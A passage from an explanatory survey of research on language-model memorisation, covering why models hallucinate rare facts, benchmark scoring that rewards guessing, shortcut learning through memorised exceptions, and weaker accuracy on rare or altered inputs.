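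The encoding test may also be too easy, because some of the facts it counts as encoded may be ones the model inferred from the context. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that were hard to guess, and the answer never appears in the text the model receives. But 100 words about a Scottish band narrow down the possible bassists more than a short question does, and a stronger model is better at using such clues. Testing a model on facts that postdate its training data would show how often the context alone is enough. Context also helps a model reproduce text it has stored. Carlini and colleagues extracted about twice as many training passages with long prompts as with short ones.

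The facts in Wikipedia are also far from the rarest. Developers probably give Wikipedia priority in training data, and other websites repeat much of its content, so a fact on a rarely viewed page may still appear many times. A detail in the minutes of one public meeting may appear only once. Calderon and Yona (2026) suggest in *Empty shelves or lost keys?* that future gains in factual accuracy may come more from better use of what models already store than from larger models or more data. That is reasonable for encyclopaedic facts, but the frequency threshold that Gu and colleagues found could still keep a model from storing much rarer ones at all.

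### Why does a well-trained model make up answers?

On WikiProfile, non-answers and partly correct answers together made up less than 5% of responses, although the prompts asked for only a short answer. When models failed, they usually gave a wrong answer. Researchers call plausible but false answers like these hallucinations.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* shows that some hallucination follows from predicting text well. Suppose the training text contains 100 statements of people's birthdays, and 20 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. By the Good-Turing estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. A model that imitates the text accurately must therefore make about 20% of its birthday statements about such people. It doesn't know their birthdays, so it has to guess among 365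 dates, and nearly all of these statements will be false.

The errors in this argument concern the unseen people. An ideal model would have stored the singletons and would get them right.

Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate, s, is the share of the N training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. With 100 million training examples, 20% of them singletons, the second term is about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so the error rate is at least 18%, minus δ. A perfectly calibrated method described in the same paper would have an error rate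 of at most 20.1% in this case, so the bound is nearly exact. With only 50,000 examples, the third term is 45 points, which pushes the bound below zero and makes it uninformative.

The model gives some answers more than a certain probability, and δ is the difference between how often those answers, taken together, occur in the model's output and how often they occur in real text. Ordinary training on next-word prediction tends to keep δ small, because if the model produced these answers too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce its loss.

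The bound is a special case of a more general one, which says that a model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice its error rate when judging whether statements are true. The judging test has equal numbers of true and false statements. In the birthday example, 20% of the true statements concern unseen people, and the model can't tell these from false ones. If it rejects all of these true statements, it is wrong on 10% of the whole test, and doubling this gives 20% again.

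The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that new questions come from the same distribution, and that the answers are random and unrelated to one another. Errors in the text would only increase hallucination. The assumption about answers is more restrictive, because it excludes anything a model could work out from a rule. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* notes that there is no statistical reason for a model to get these wrong, and gives comparisons between numbers as an example.

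There is also no statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong when they appear more than once in training. Most academic papers appear in several indexes and on their authors' web pages, so the bound doesn't explain why models invent references. Models may lack the capacity to store every title, or they may fail to recall titles they have stored, which the best learner in the theory never does. The singleton rate is therefore only a minimum error rate, and real models can do much worse.

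### Changing the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained models on data with different singleton rates. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film records, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from 0 to about 50%.

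False records rose only half as fast as the singleton rate. This is consistent with the theory, because miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose. But Miao and Kearns didn't check the inequality, because the size of the effect varied widely between models and datasets. Their results support the direction of the relationship more than its exact size. Small language models fine-tuned on invented biographies also hallucinated less when there were fewer singletons.

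If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, making it less calibrated should reduce hallucination. Miao and Kearns tested this by repeating a random 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training. With a singleton rate of about 28% in the data, hallucination fell by about 40% in T5-Small, a model that reads its whole input before writing. The model had become overconfident about the repeated biographies, so it produced more statements of the kind it had learned well and fewer uncertain ones. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but would have kept improving without the repetition.

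The method worked differently in two versions of GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chatbots. Repeating examples late in training made hallucination worse, while repeating them early reduced it by 8% to 10%. Even where the method works, it makes the model less likely to generate rare facts but doesn't teach it any.

### When an unseen statement is probably true

The original bound also assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that this would make discovery practically impossible, since false statements vastly outnumber true ones. In science, existing knowledge makes some new statements far more plausible than others, so a chemist can suggest an untested compound with a good chance of having the desired properties.

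One extension of the theory adds a set of plausible candidate facts. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, a model that proposes candidates makes one discovery for every hallucination. If each has one chance in ten, the model produces nine hallucinations for every discovery. The singleton rate limits both discoveries and hallucinations, because both come from outside the training data.

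To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a result published after the model's training data ended. In both fields, training sets with more singletons led to more discoveries. Repeated training weakened this relationship by making the models less calibrated, as the theory predicts. Removing singletons from training data to reduce hallucination could therefore also reduce discoveries in fields where new statements are partly predictable.

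### Grading that rewards guessing

The bound applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be badly calibrated in the sense of the theorem, because its output wouldn't resemble its training text. Developers can move a model in this direction during post-training, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

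Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models still guess because of the way developers test them. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday, with a one in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

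They propose stating a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

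Suppose two models have each learned the answers to 70 out of 100 questions. One declines to answer the remaining 30, and the other guesses and gets three of them right.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model that guesses | 73 | 27 | 0 | 73 | 46 | −8 |
| Model that declines | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

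The guessing model scores higher on ordinary accuracy, although more than a quarter of its answers are false. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to penalise wrong answers, since a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. They also want each test to state the confidence target openly, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. If the penalty were hidden, a cautious model would do better on some tests and a bold one on others, and neither would be best overall.

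### What abstaining costs

Training a model to abstain can also make it withhold rare facts that it has learned. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes how post-training can teach a model to hedge or decline when a question is obscure, because wrong answers are penalised. The WikiProfile results suggest that this loss could be large. A model that declined whenever direct recall failed would miss the 15% to 22% of facts that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 could recall only by reasoning. It would do better to reason first and decline only if its confidence was still low.

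Hallucinations still caused practical problems in 2026. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites a public tracker that by June had listed 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Lawyers may also have used AI more, so the increase doesn't show that models had become less accurate.

Voss also reports results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the company Artificial Analysis, as of 7 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then unreleased, had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The minimum matters because a model could reach a rate of zero by declining every question. If a model answered 45% of the questions correctly and 4.2% wrongly, it would have left about half of them without a full answer. A model can therefore have a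 low hallucination rate because it abstains when it would otherwise be wrong, even if it can't recall most rare facts.

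## Why do shortcuts survive when a network memorises the exceptions?

A network can fit its training data perfectly by memorising examples that a better rule would have predicted. This can happen when the data contains a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label for most training examples but does not define it. Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels using 1,000 photographs. In 950 of them, cows stand on grass and camels on sand. The other 50 show cows on sand or camels on grass. A network can avoid all training errors by recognising the animals, but it can also do so by using the background and memorising the 50 exceptions.

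The networks differ on new photographs. If 5% of these are exceptions too, the network that uses the background gets about 95% right, but it gets nearly all the exceptions wrong, except those that closely resemble a memorised one. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore close to zero. If both animals appear equally often on both backgrounds, the network is right only about half the time.

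### How memorising weakens the training signal

With the standard loss, each image changes the network's output in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. A network that uses only the background does best by giving a probability of 0.95 to the animal that usually goes with it. All 1,000 images favour using the animal instead, so the total signal in that direction is

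950 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.95 = 95

The 50 exceptions supply half of the total training signal. Once the network has memorised them and gives every correct label a probability of 0.999, each of the 1,000 examples contributes only 0.001, so the total falls to 1. Training can still teach the network to recognise the animals, but the signal is about a hundredth as strong as before.

This assumes that the network learns the background first. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for this. At the start of training, all 1,000 images favour using the animal, while 950 favour using the background and 50 count against it, a net 900. The network therefore learns the background faster if it is more than about 1.1 times as strong a feature as the animal. In general, the condition is

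β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the true feature, and α is the share of examples in which the shortcut holds. Early in training, the network then does worse than a coin flip on the exceptions, however clearly they show the animal. The proof covers a simplified model of very wide networks. A standard image classifier also learned the background first on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match their habitat.

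Bayat and colleagues tested whether a shortcut does lasting harm without memorisation. Each example in their artificial data had one number for the true feature and another for a shortcut that held in 90% of training examples. They scaled up the shortcut number so that the classifier would learn it sooner. In one version of the data, each example also had its own random numbers, which the classifier could use to identify it. Without the random numbers, the classifier used the shortcut at first, but the exceptions kept the loss high until it switched to the true feature. When the random numbers were included, it memorised the exceptions and never switched.

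They then proved a similar result for linear models. If each example has enough random numbers to make it distinct, and the shortcut's scale is much larger than σ√(d/m), the trained model follows the shortcut on virtually all new inputs. Here d is how many random numbers each example has, σ is their typical size and m is the number of training examples that fit the shortcut. The more examples fit the shortcut, the weaker it can be. The theorem applies as the amount of data grows without limit, and it requires the shortcut to hold in only slightly more than half of the training examples.

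### Larger networks and the cost of memorising

A larger network can memorise more exceptions, which may make it worse on the groups that need a better rule. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, using Waterbirds and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair. Blond men were the smallest group, so gender could act as a shortcut. The researchers trained models of many sizes, both in the ordinary way and with small groups weighted more heavily so that every group counted equally. The table gives the error on the worst group.

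| Dataset | Training | Best small model | Models large enough to fit all the training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | Small groups upweighted | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | Small groups upweighted | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |
| CelebA | Ordinary | over 50% | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | about 44% | about 44% |

Average error fell as the models grew. With ordinary training, it reached 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds, but the models still misclassified about half or more of the worst group. Larger models did worse on this group only when the researchers had upweighted small groups. A small model can't memorise all the exceptions, so the extra weight makes it use features that work for every group. A large model can reach zero training error however the examples are weighted. In the linear case, the weighting doesn't affect the final model.

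But a large model could also fit every example by using the true feature. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training leads to the shortcut because it favours the solution that memorises the fewest examples. Suppose the animal is too blurred to recognise in 10% of the cow and camel photographs. A network that uses only the animal then has to memorise about 100 images, compared with 50 for a network that uses the background.

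In one linear model, memorising an example requires larger parameters, and training finds the solution with the smallest parameters that fits the data. When the true feature is noisy and the shortcut is not, the squared size of the parameters grows with the number of exceptions if the solution uses the shortcut, but with the size of the whole dataset if it uses the true feature. Training therefore favours the shortcut when exceptions are rare, because that solution needs smaller parameters.

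The proof that large models fail requires the shortcut to hold in at least 99.95% of the data. In simulations where it held in 90%, the worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. When the groups were equally common, large models did better than small ones. Discarding majority images from CelebA and Waterbirds until the groups were equal in size had the same effect, as the account predicts. Sagawa and colleagues caution that networks may rely on real shortcuts for other reasons, such as the shortcut being simpler than the true feature.

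### How much of the failure is memorisation?

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared training and test accuracy on each group in Waterbirds. A standard network scored 97.3% in training and 97.0% on new images for landbirds on land, but only 47.8% and 35.7% for landbirds on water. Switching off two neurons changed training accuracy by as much as 12 points on a minority group, while switching off three changed it by at most 2.2 points on the majority groups. Accuracy on new minority images stayed fairly stable, which suggests those neurons mainly helped with particular training images.

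The 12-point gap between training and test accuracy fits the memorisation account, but the network misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water even during training. Most of its errors on this group therefore came from the shortcut alone. Memorisation matters more in networks that train until they fit every exception, because the shortcut's errors no longer show up in their training accuracy.

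### Training with held-out predictions

Accuracy on images outside the training set reveals a network's reliance on a shortcut, and Bayat and colleagues use this in a method called memorisation-aware training. They first train two networks on separate random halves of the data, so that each example has class probabilities from a network that never trained on it. They then train a new network, adding the logarithm of each of these held-out probabilities to its score for that class.

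Suppose the held-out prediction for a cow on sand is 5% cow and 95% camel. "Camel" then starts with an advantage of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, which the new network has to overcome. For a cow on grass, "cow" starts with the same advantage, so the network has less to learn from that image. The adjustment already includes what the background predicts, so the network gains little by learning the background again, and the training signal favours learning to recognise the animal.

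The table compares this method with ordinary training on two image datasets and two text datasets. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words act as a shortcut. In CivilComments, where the task is to decide whether a comment is toxic, the shortcut is the mention of groups such as women or Muslims.

| Dataset | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, new method | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary | Worst-group accuracy, new method |
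| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 90.4% | 72.6% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 95.6% | 92.4% | 47.2% | 90.5% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 79.4% | 67.9% | 74.6% |
| CivilComments | 83.1% | 84.3% | 69.5% | 74.0% |

For these results, the researchers used group labels to choose the best version of each model, but not to train it. Two rival methods did better on Waterbirds under the same conditions. Without any group labels, the gain on CivilComments shrank from 4.5 points to 0.9, but the gains on the image datasets were still large, at 21.7 points on Waterbirds and 35.6 on CelebA.

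Average accuracy fell on three of the four datasets, which is natural when a network gives up a shortcut that still works for most test examples. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off, in which relying on a shortcut can lower the test loss when the test and training data come from the same distribution.

### When does a memorised example help?

In Feldman's theory, memorising rare examples can raise accuracy, but in these experiments it can prevent a network from learning a better rule. The outcome depends on whether the network could have predicted the example's label from the rest of the data. If a dataset has one photograph of a coot, the network can't learn what coots are called from the other photographs. The coot photograph represents a subpopulation with its own label, so memorising it helps the network label later coots. A cow on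 sand is an exception only to the background rule. The other 999 photographs contain enough information for the network to learn to recognise the cow, but it memorises the photograph instead.

Li and colleagues divide the long tail into rare classes, unusual but valid examples, and noise. This division doesn't separate the coot from the cow on sand, because both are valid and rare. Feldman's memorisation score doesn't separate them either in a network that uses the background, since it would be near 1 for both. But in a network that recognises the animals, the cow's score would drop to about zero, while the coot's would stay high.

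Researchers can test this by discouraging the shortcut and checking whether the network memorises less of the rare group and classifies new members of that group more accurately. On Waterbirds, minority images had higher estimated memorisation scores than majority images under ordinary training. With the method of Bayat and colleagues, the scores were lower overall and similar across groups, and worst-group accuracy rose by 15.5 points. The network had therefore been memorising images it could have classified with a better rule.

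When Feldman and Zhang removed memorised images from the CIFAR-100 training set, accuracy on similar test images fell sharply. This shows that memorising those images was better than not having them, but not how many of them a better rule would have covered. A memorised photograph of a cow on sand, for example, could improve accuracy on a nearly identical photograph even if a better rule would have covered both.

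How easily a network can tell individual examples apart also matters. Bayat and colleagues fitted models to noisy points along a curve, again adding random numbers to identify each point. When these numbers were small, the model learned the curve and memorised only the noise, which did no harm. When they were ten times larger, it learned the curve only partly and memorised the rest. Bayat and colleagues call the harmless case "good" memorisation and compare it to Feldman and Zhang's findings. It is closer to benign overfitting, because memorising noise doesn't help with new points.

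### Does pretraining weaken the effect?

Pretraining doesn't remove the problem, since Bayat and colleagues started from pretrained networks on all four datasets. But it can help a network learn a rule from a few exceptions. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained models on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence usually implies the second if they share most of their words. Only 727 of the 393,000 training pairs were clear exceptions, in which the first sentence contained every word of the second but did not imply it. On a test built around such exceptions, a model without pretraining scored 49.9%, about the same as guessing, while pretrained models scored between 62.5% and 77.1%.

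When the researchers removed enough of the exceptions from the training data, most of the pretrained models also fell to near chance. Pretraining therefore made the exceptions more useful but couldn't replace them. Pretraining gave little or no benefit on a second task, recognising paraphrases, where the exceptions involved longer and more complex sentences.

Other studies disagree about how general the benefit is. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that larger pretrained models did better on the worst group in Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but not in CelebA. Larger models trained from scratch did no better on any of the three datasets. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) concludes that pretraining helps models extrapolate but doesn't correct biases in the dataset used for later training. One possible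 explanation is that pretraining helps only when it strengthens the true feature more than the shortcut, which would raise β_c relative to β_s in Fazla and Hashemi's condition.

Shortcuts remain common in large pretrained models. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images to text, without training them further. Model size correlated with accuracy on ImageNet at 0.68, but with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead, at only 0.05. Among models that differed only in size, the larger ones averaged 4.2 points lower on the worst group in UrbanCars, although they did better about as often as they did worse. The amount of pretraining data correlated more strongly with worst-group accuracy, at 0.41.

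In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 real images in which a misleading cue led GPT-4o to answer a question wrongly, such as a person walking with ski poles who appears to be skiing. All 15 models they tested, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, compared with 64% to 85% on ordinary questions. The test is unusually hard because it uses images that GPT-4o got wrong, but the best model still reached only 51% on newly generated images with the same cues.

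Both studies show that shortcuts survive in large models, but neither measured memorisation, so they don't show why. Memorised exceptions may matter less during the pretraining of large language models, which have far more text than they can store. Exceptions that a model can't memorise keep adding to its loss. The results in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) fit this explanation. With suitably balanced classes, increasing model size improved worst-group accuracy by up to 40 points among models that had not fitted all their training data, but by at most 12 points among those that had. Memorisation becomes a problem again when a large model is fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, because it then has enough capacity to memorise every exception.

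## How reliable are models on inputs that were rare or absent in training?

Suppose a model gets 99% of common inputs right and 60% of rare ones. If rare inputs make up 5% of a test, as they did of the training data, the model scores about 97% (0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 60). If they make up half of what users send, its accuracy drops to about 80%. A second model that gets 97% of both kinds right would have about the same test score but be about 18 points more accurate on users' inputs.

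Average scores also give developers little reason to work on rare inputs. Raising the first model's accuracy on them from 60% to 80% would add only one point to its test score, but ten points to its accuracy in use. Scoring rare inputs separately would reveal the problem, but a test of 1,000 questions would contain only 50 of them, so the 60% estimate would have a standard error of about 7 points.

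Only the proportions change in this example. New combinations and new items can lower accuracy further. Models get rare facts wrong, such as a person's birthday, because no rule can supply them. But models also do worse on rare inputs when a simple rule gives the answer.

### Common and rare versions of the same task

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks with exactly one right answer, such as decoding shift ciphers. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers online, so it is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2. The decoding procedure is the same for either shift, but both models did much better on rot-13. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait,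 we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

Accuracy also depended on how probable the input and the answer were as text. To vary this probability, the researchers took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words to make the least likely set. The table shows some of GPT-4's results, including one for Pig Latin, a word game that moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "-ay".

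| Task | What varied | Common or likely version | Rare or unlikely version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translating into Pig Latin | the rules of the game | 42% | 23% |
| Decoding rot-13 | the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding into rot-13 | the input | 21% | 11% |

McCoy and colleagues had predicted these effects from the way language models learn. A model looks for the most probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule that probability is proportional to

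P(input | output) × P(output)

In a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every answer except the right one, so the second shouldn't matter. But a trained model only approximates the first factor. Suppose it estimates that the coded letters are 20 times as likely to stand for the right word as for a particular wrong one. If the wrong word is 100 times as common in that context, the model will favour the wrong word by 5 to 1.

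The difficulty of the procedure can't explain these results, since a shift of 2 takes no more steps to undo than a shift of 13. An inability to see individual letters can't explain them either, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly. However, the researchers compared tasks that already differed in frequency, so some other difference between the tasks could have contributed.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers inserted examples of special tasks into the training data of OLMo models and varied how often each task appeared. The examples all differed, so a model had to learn the task rather than store answers. At low frequencies, larger models learned the tasks and smaller ones didn't, much as larger models learn rarer facts.

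Models can have trouble even copying rare tokens. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that five Pythia models all copied rare tokens less accurately than a control set. These models have at most 1.4 billion parameters and did poorly on the hardest version of the task with any tokens, so the result may not hold for large models.

### What reasoning changes

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that GPT-4's accuracy on shift ciphers was zero for most shift sizes when it answered directly, but averaged 32% when it was prompted to write out its steps. GPT-4's scores are now mainly of historical interest.

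OpenAI trained o1 specifically to reason. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy. It scored 99.9% on the much rarer task of using the second letters. It also did about equally well on the common and rare versions of four other tasks.

Those tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference, so the researchers made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It also decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12 when the hidden sentence was unlikely. The probability of the answer still had a large effect. Accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. One possible reason is that a model's written reasoning is also generated text,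 so it may favour probable words too.

Models can make errors on familiar topics when the correct answer is unexpected. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on the findings of published policy studies. A study's citation count had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.84). Models were right only 39% of the time about a famous experiment in which daycare centres fined parents for collecting their children late. The fines made lateness more common, which most people wouldn't expect. Step-by-step reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17 in general, but by only about 5 when the finding was counter-intuitive.

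This is evidence against the idea that rare topics alone cause such errors, although citation counts only roughly indicate how often a study appears in training text. It fits the finding that models favour probable answers, since an intuitive answer is usually more probable.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models the same questions about everyday causes and effects. People averaged 71% and tended to make similar mistakes to the models. This similarity remained after the researchers controlled for how common the word sequences were, so word frequency can't fully explain it. People and models might still share broader expectations about what usually causes what.

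### New combinations of familiar parts

A model may handle every part of a problem correctly and still fail when the parts appear in a new combination. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) propose a limit on how far a model can generalise by matching patterns. Suppose the training data give the same answers about "France's capital" and "the Louvre's city" in several contexts, such as the mayor and the river. A learner can then treat the two phrases as interchangeable. If it has seen the population of the Louvre's city, it can give the population of France's capital. The coverage of a dataset is everything the learner can reach from the training examples through such swaps. According to the principle, a learner that relies only on these swaps can't reliably generalise beyond that coverage.

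To test this, Chang and colleagues trained transformers on invented two-step questions with randomly assigned answers. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance (2%), because each question depended on a random value that the model could not have observed. Inside the coverage, the model learned to swap two phrases sooner when they shared more contexts. When they shared few, it learned slowly even with very long training. All the parts were equally common in these experiments, but Chang and colleagues point out that rare combinations in real data would have few shared contexts for the model to learn from.

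The number of examples needed grew at least with the square of the number of symbols, so doubling the symbols required at least four times as many examples. A model 20 times larger needed no fewer. But the answers were deliberately random, which ruled out other ways to generalise, such as learning that the order of two numbers doesn't matter in addition or reusing one operation in several places. The principle therefore doesn't limit a model that has found a rule.

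Models sometimes appear to succeed at a new combination of operations because it is equivalent to one they saw in training. For example, keeping only the vowels in a string and then sorting them gives the same result as sorting the string and then keeping the vowels. A model trained on the first sequence can get the second right without having learned to combine operations. When *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* removed such equivalent sequences from the training data, the accuracy of models that answered directly fell to nearly zero.

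In other cases, models fail because of the format of the training data. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained a small transformer on single facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and on two-step questions, such as when Barack's wife was born. The model saw every fact during training, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-step question. It could answer almost none of the two-step questions about those facts.

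Venuto and Venuto then presented every fact in an additional format, using a placeholder to move it to the second-step position of a two-step question. After long training, the model could combine the held-out facts too. The method failed when only the held-out facts had the new format, so the model apparently needed the format to link them to facts it had already been trained to combine. The experiment shows that neither missing knowledge nor the transformer design caused the original failure, at least for two-step questions on artificial data.

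### Skills that interfere with each other

A model can also answer nearly all ordinary examples correctly with a method that breaks down on unusual ones. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers below 1,000. People start with the units, because they may need to carry a digit to the next column. The transformers learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units last. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit with a random one, the models couldn't learn the lower digits either. They conclude that models learn the strongest correlations first and build later skills on those instead of on the usual procedure.

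In another task, a transformer learned to sort four numbers with an error rate of 1.7% on ordinary examples. It learned to compare digits in all four positions at about the same time, and these comparisons sometimes interfered with each other. For example, the hundreds digits determine the correct order of 6,589 and 6,682, but the last digits are in the opposite order. When digits conflicted in this way, the model combined digits from different inputs into a new number 6.6% of the time, compared with 3.6% when the digits agreed, as in 6,582 and 6,689. The correct procedure stops at the hundreds digit in both cases, so conflicting last digits do not make it harder to apply.

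Larger models with up to 100 million parameters, and a pretrained model with about a billion, still learned addition from the highest digit down. Training on written steps changed the order of learning, but not to the human order.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten open language models on word problems that required adding several numbers. All ten became less accurate as the researchers added one to six clauses to the problems, often because the models left out a number or counted one twice. These mistakes resemble the sorting errors, but longer sums are also harder in themselves. If a model handled each clause correctly 98% of the time, six more clauses would lower its accuracy by about 11% even if long problems were common in training.

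### Rare concepts and altered pictures

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) examined how performance on a concept depends on its frequency in the training data, using 34 models that match images to text or generate images. The researchers collected 4,029 concepts from standard tests and counted the training examples that had each concept in both the image and the caption. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of this count. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 therefore helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, although the first step requires 900 more examples and the second requires 9,000.

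Concept frequency still predicted performance when the researchers removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million and used a model trained on the rest. It also predicted performance when the training data were entirely synthetic. Near-copies of test images in the training data are therefore an unlikely explanation for better performance on common concepts. However, some rare concepts may also be harder to recognise, since two rare types of aircraft, for example, can look more alike than a cat and a dog.

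Altered pictures of familiar things separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty more clearly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on pictures of well-known subjects edited to add, for example, a fifth leg to a dog or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. The models answered every question about the original pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers described the familiar version. Accuracy was only 2% on pictures with extra legs.

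The models gave the right number of legs for an ordinary dog, whether by counting or from memory, so an unfamiliar subject can't explain the errors. Failure to detect the extra leg also seems unlikely, because a simple classifier given only the output of a vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, got leg counts right 95% of the time. This test requires access to a model's internals, which the makers of the five main models don't provide, so it is only indirect evidence about those models.

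Removing the background raised accuracy to 38% and cut familiar answers to 35%, but other wrong answers rose from 7% to about 27%. The models often miscounted even without the strong cue of a familiar scene, so defaulting to familiar answers doesn't explain all their errors.

The expected answer can come from the input itself rather than from training. Vo and colleagues also drew grids of dots or lines that followed a new pattern, with one cell that broke it. Accuracy on the odd cell was 22%, and more than half of the wrong answers matched the pattern in the surrounding cells.

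These scores are for models from 2025, but models in 2026 were still less accurate on altered pictures than on real ones. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that putting 16 examples in the prompt raised a 235-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 27 points on altered pictures and 3 points on real ones. The examples didn't change the vision encoder, so much of the original failure must have come from how the model used the encoder's output. On counting questions, the examples lowered accuracy on real pictures by about 6 points, which suggests that counting was still unreliable. Vo and colleagues had found that examples didn't help, so the benefit may depend on the model or the task.

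### Easy questions and consistent answers

By late 2026, the best models answered most easy questions correctly, but not consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One question shows a row of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the researchers could test whether a model was right across a whole group and on repeated attempts.

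| Measure | Result for the five best models |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy on a single attempt | 96–98% |
| Success on a group when a model had several chances | 100% |
| Success on a group when every answer had to be right | 80.5–92.4% (average 85.8%) |

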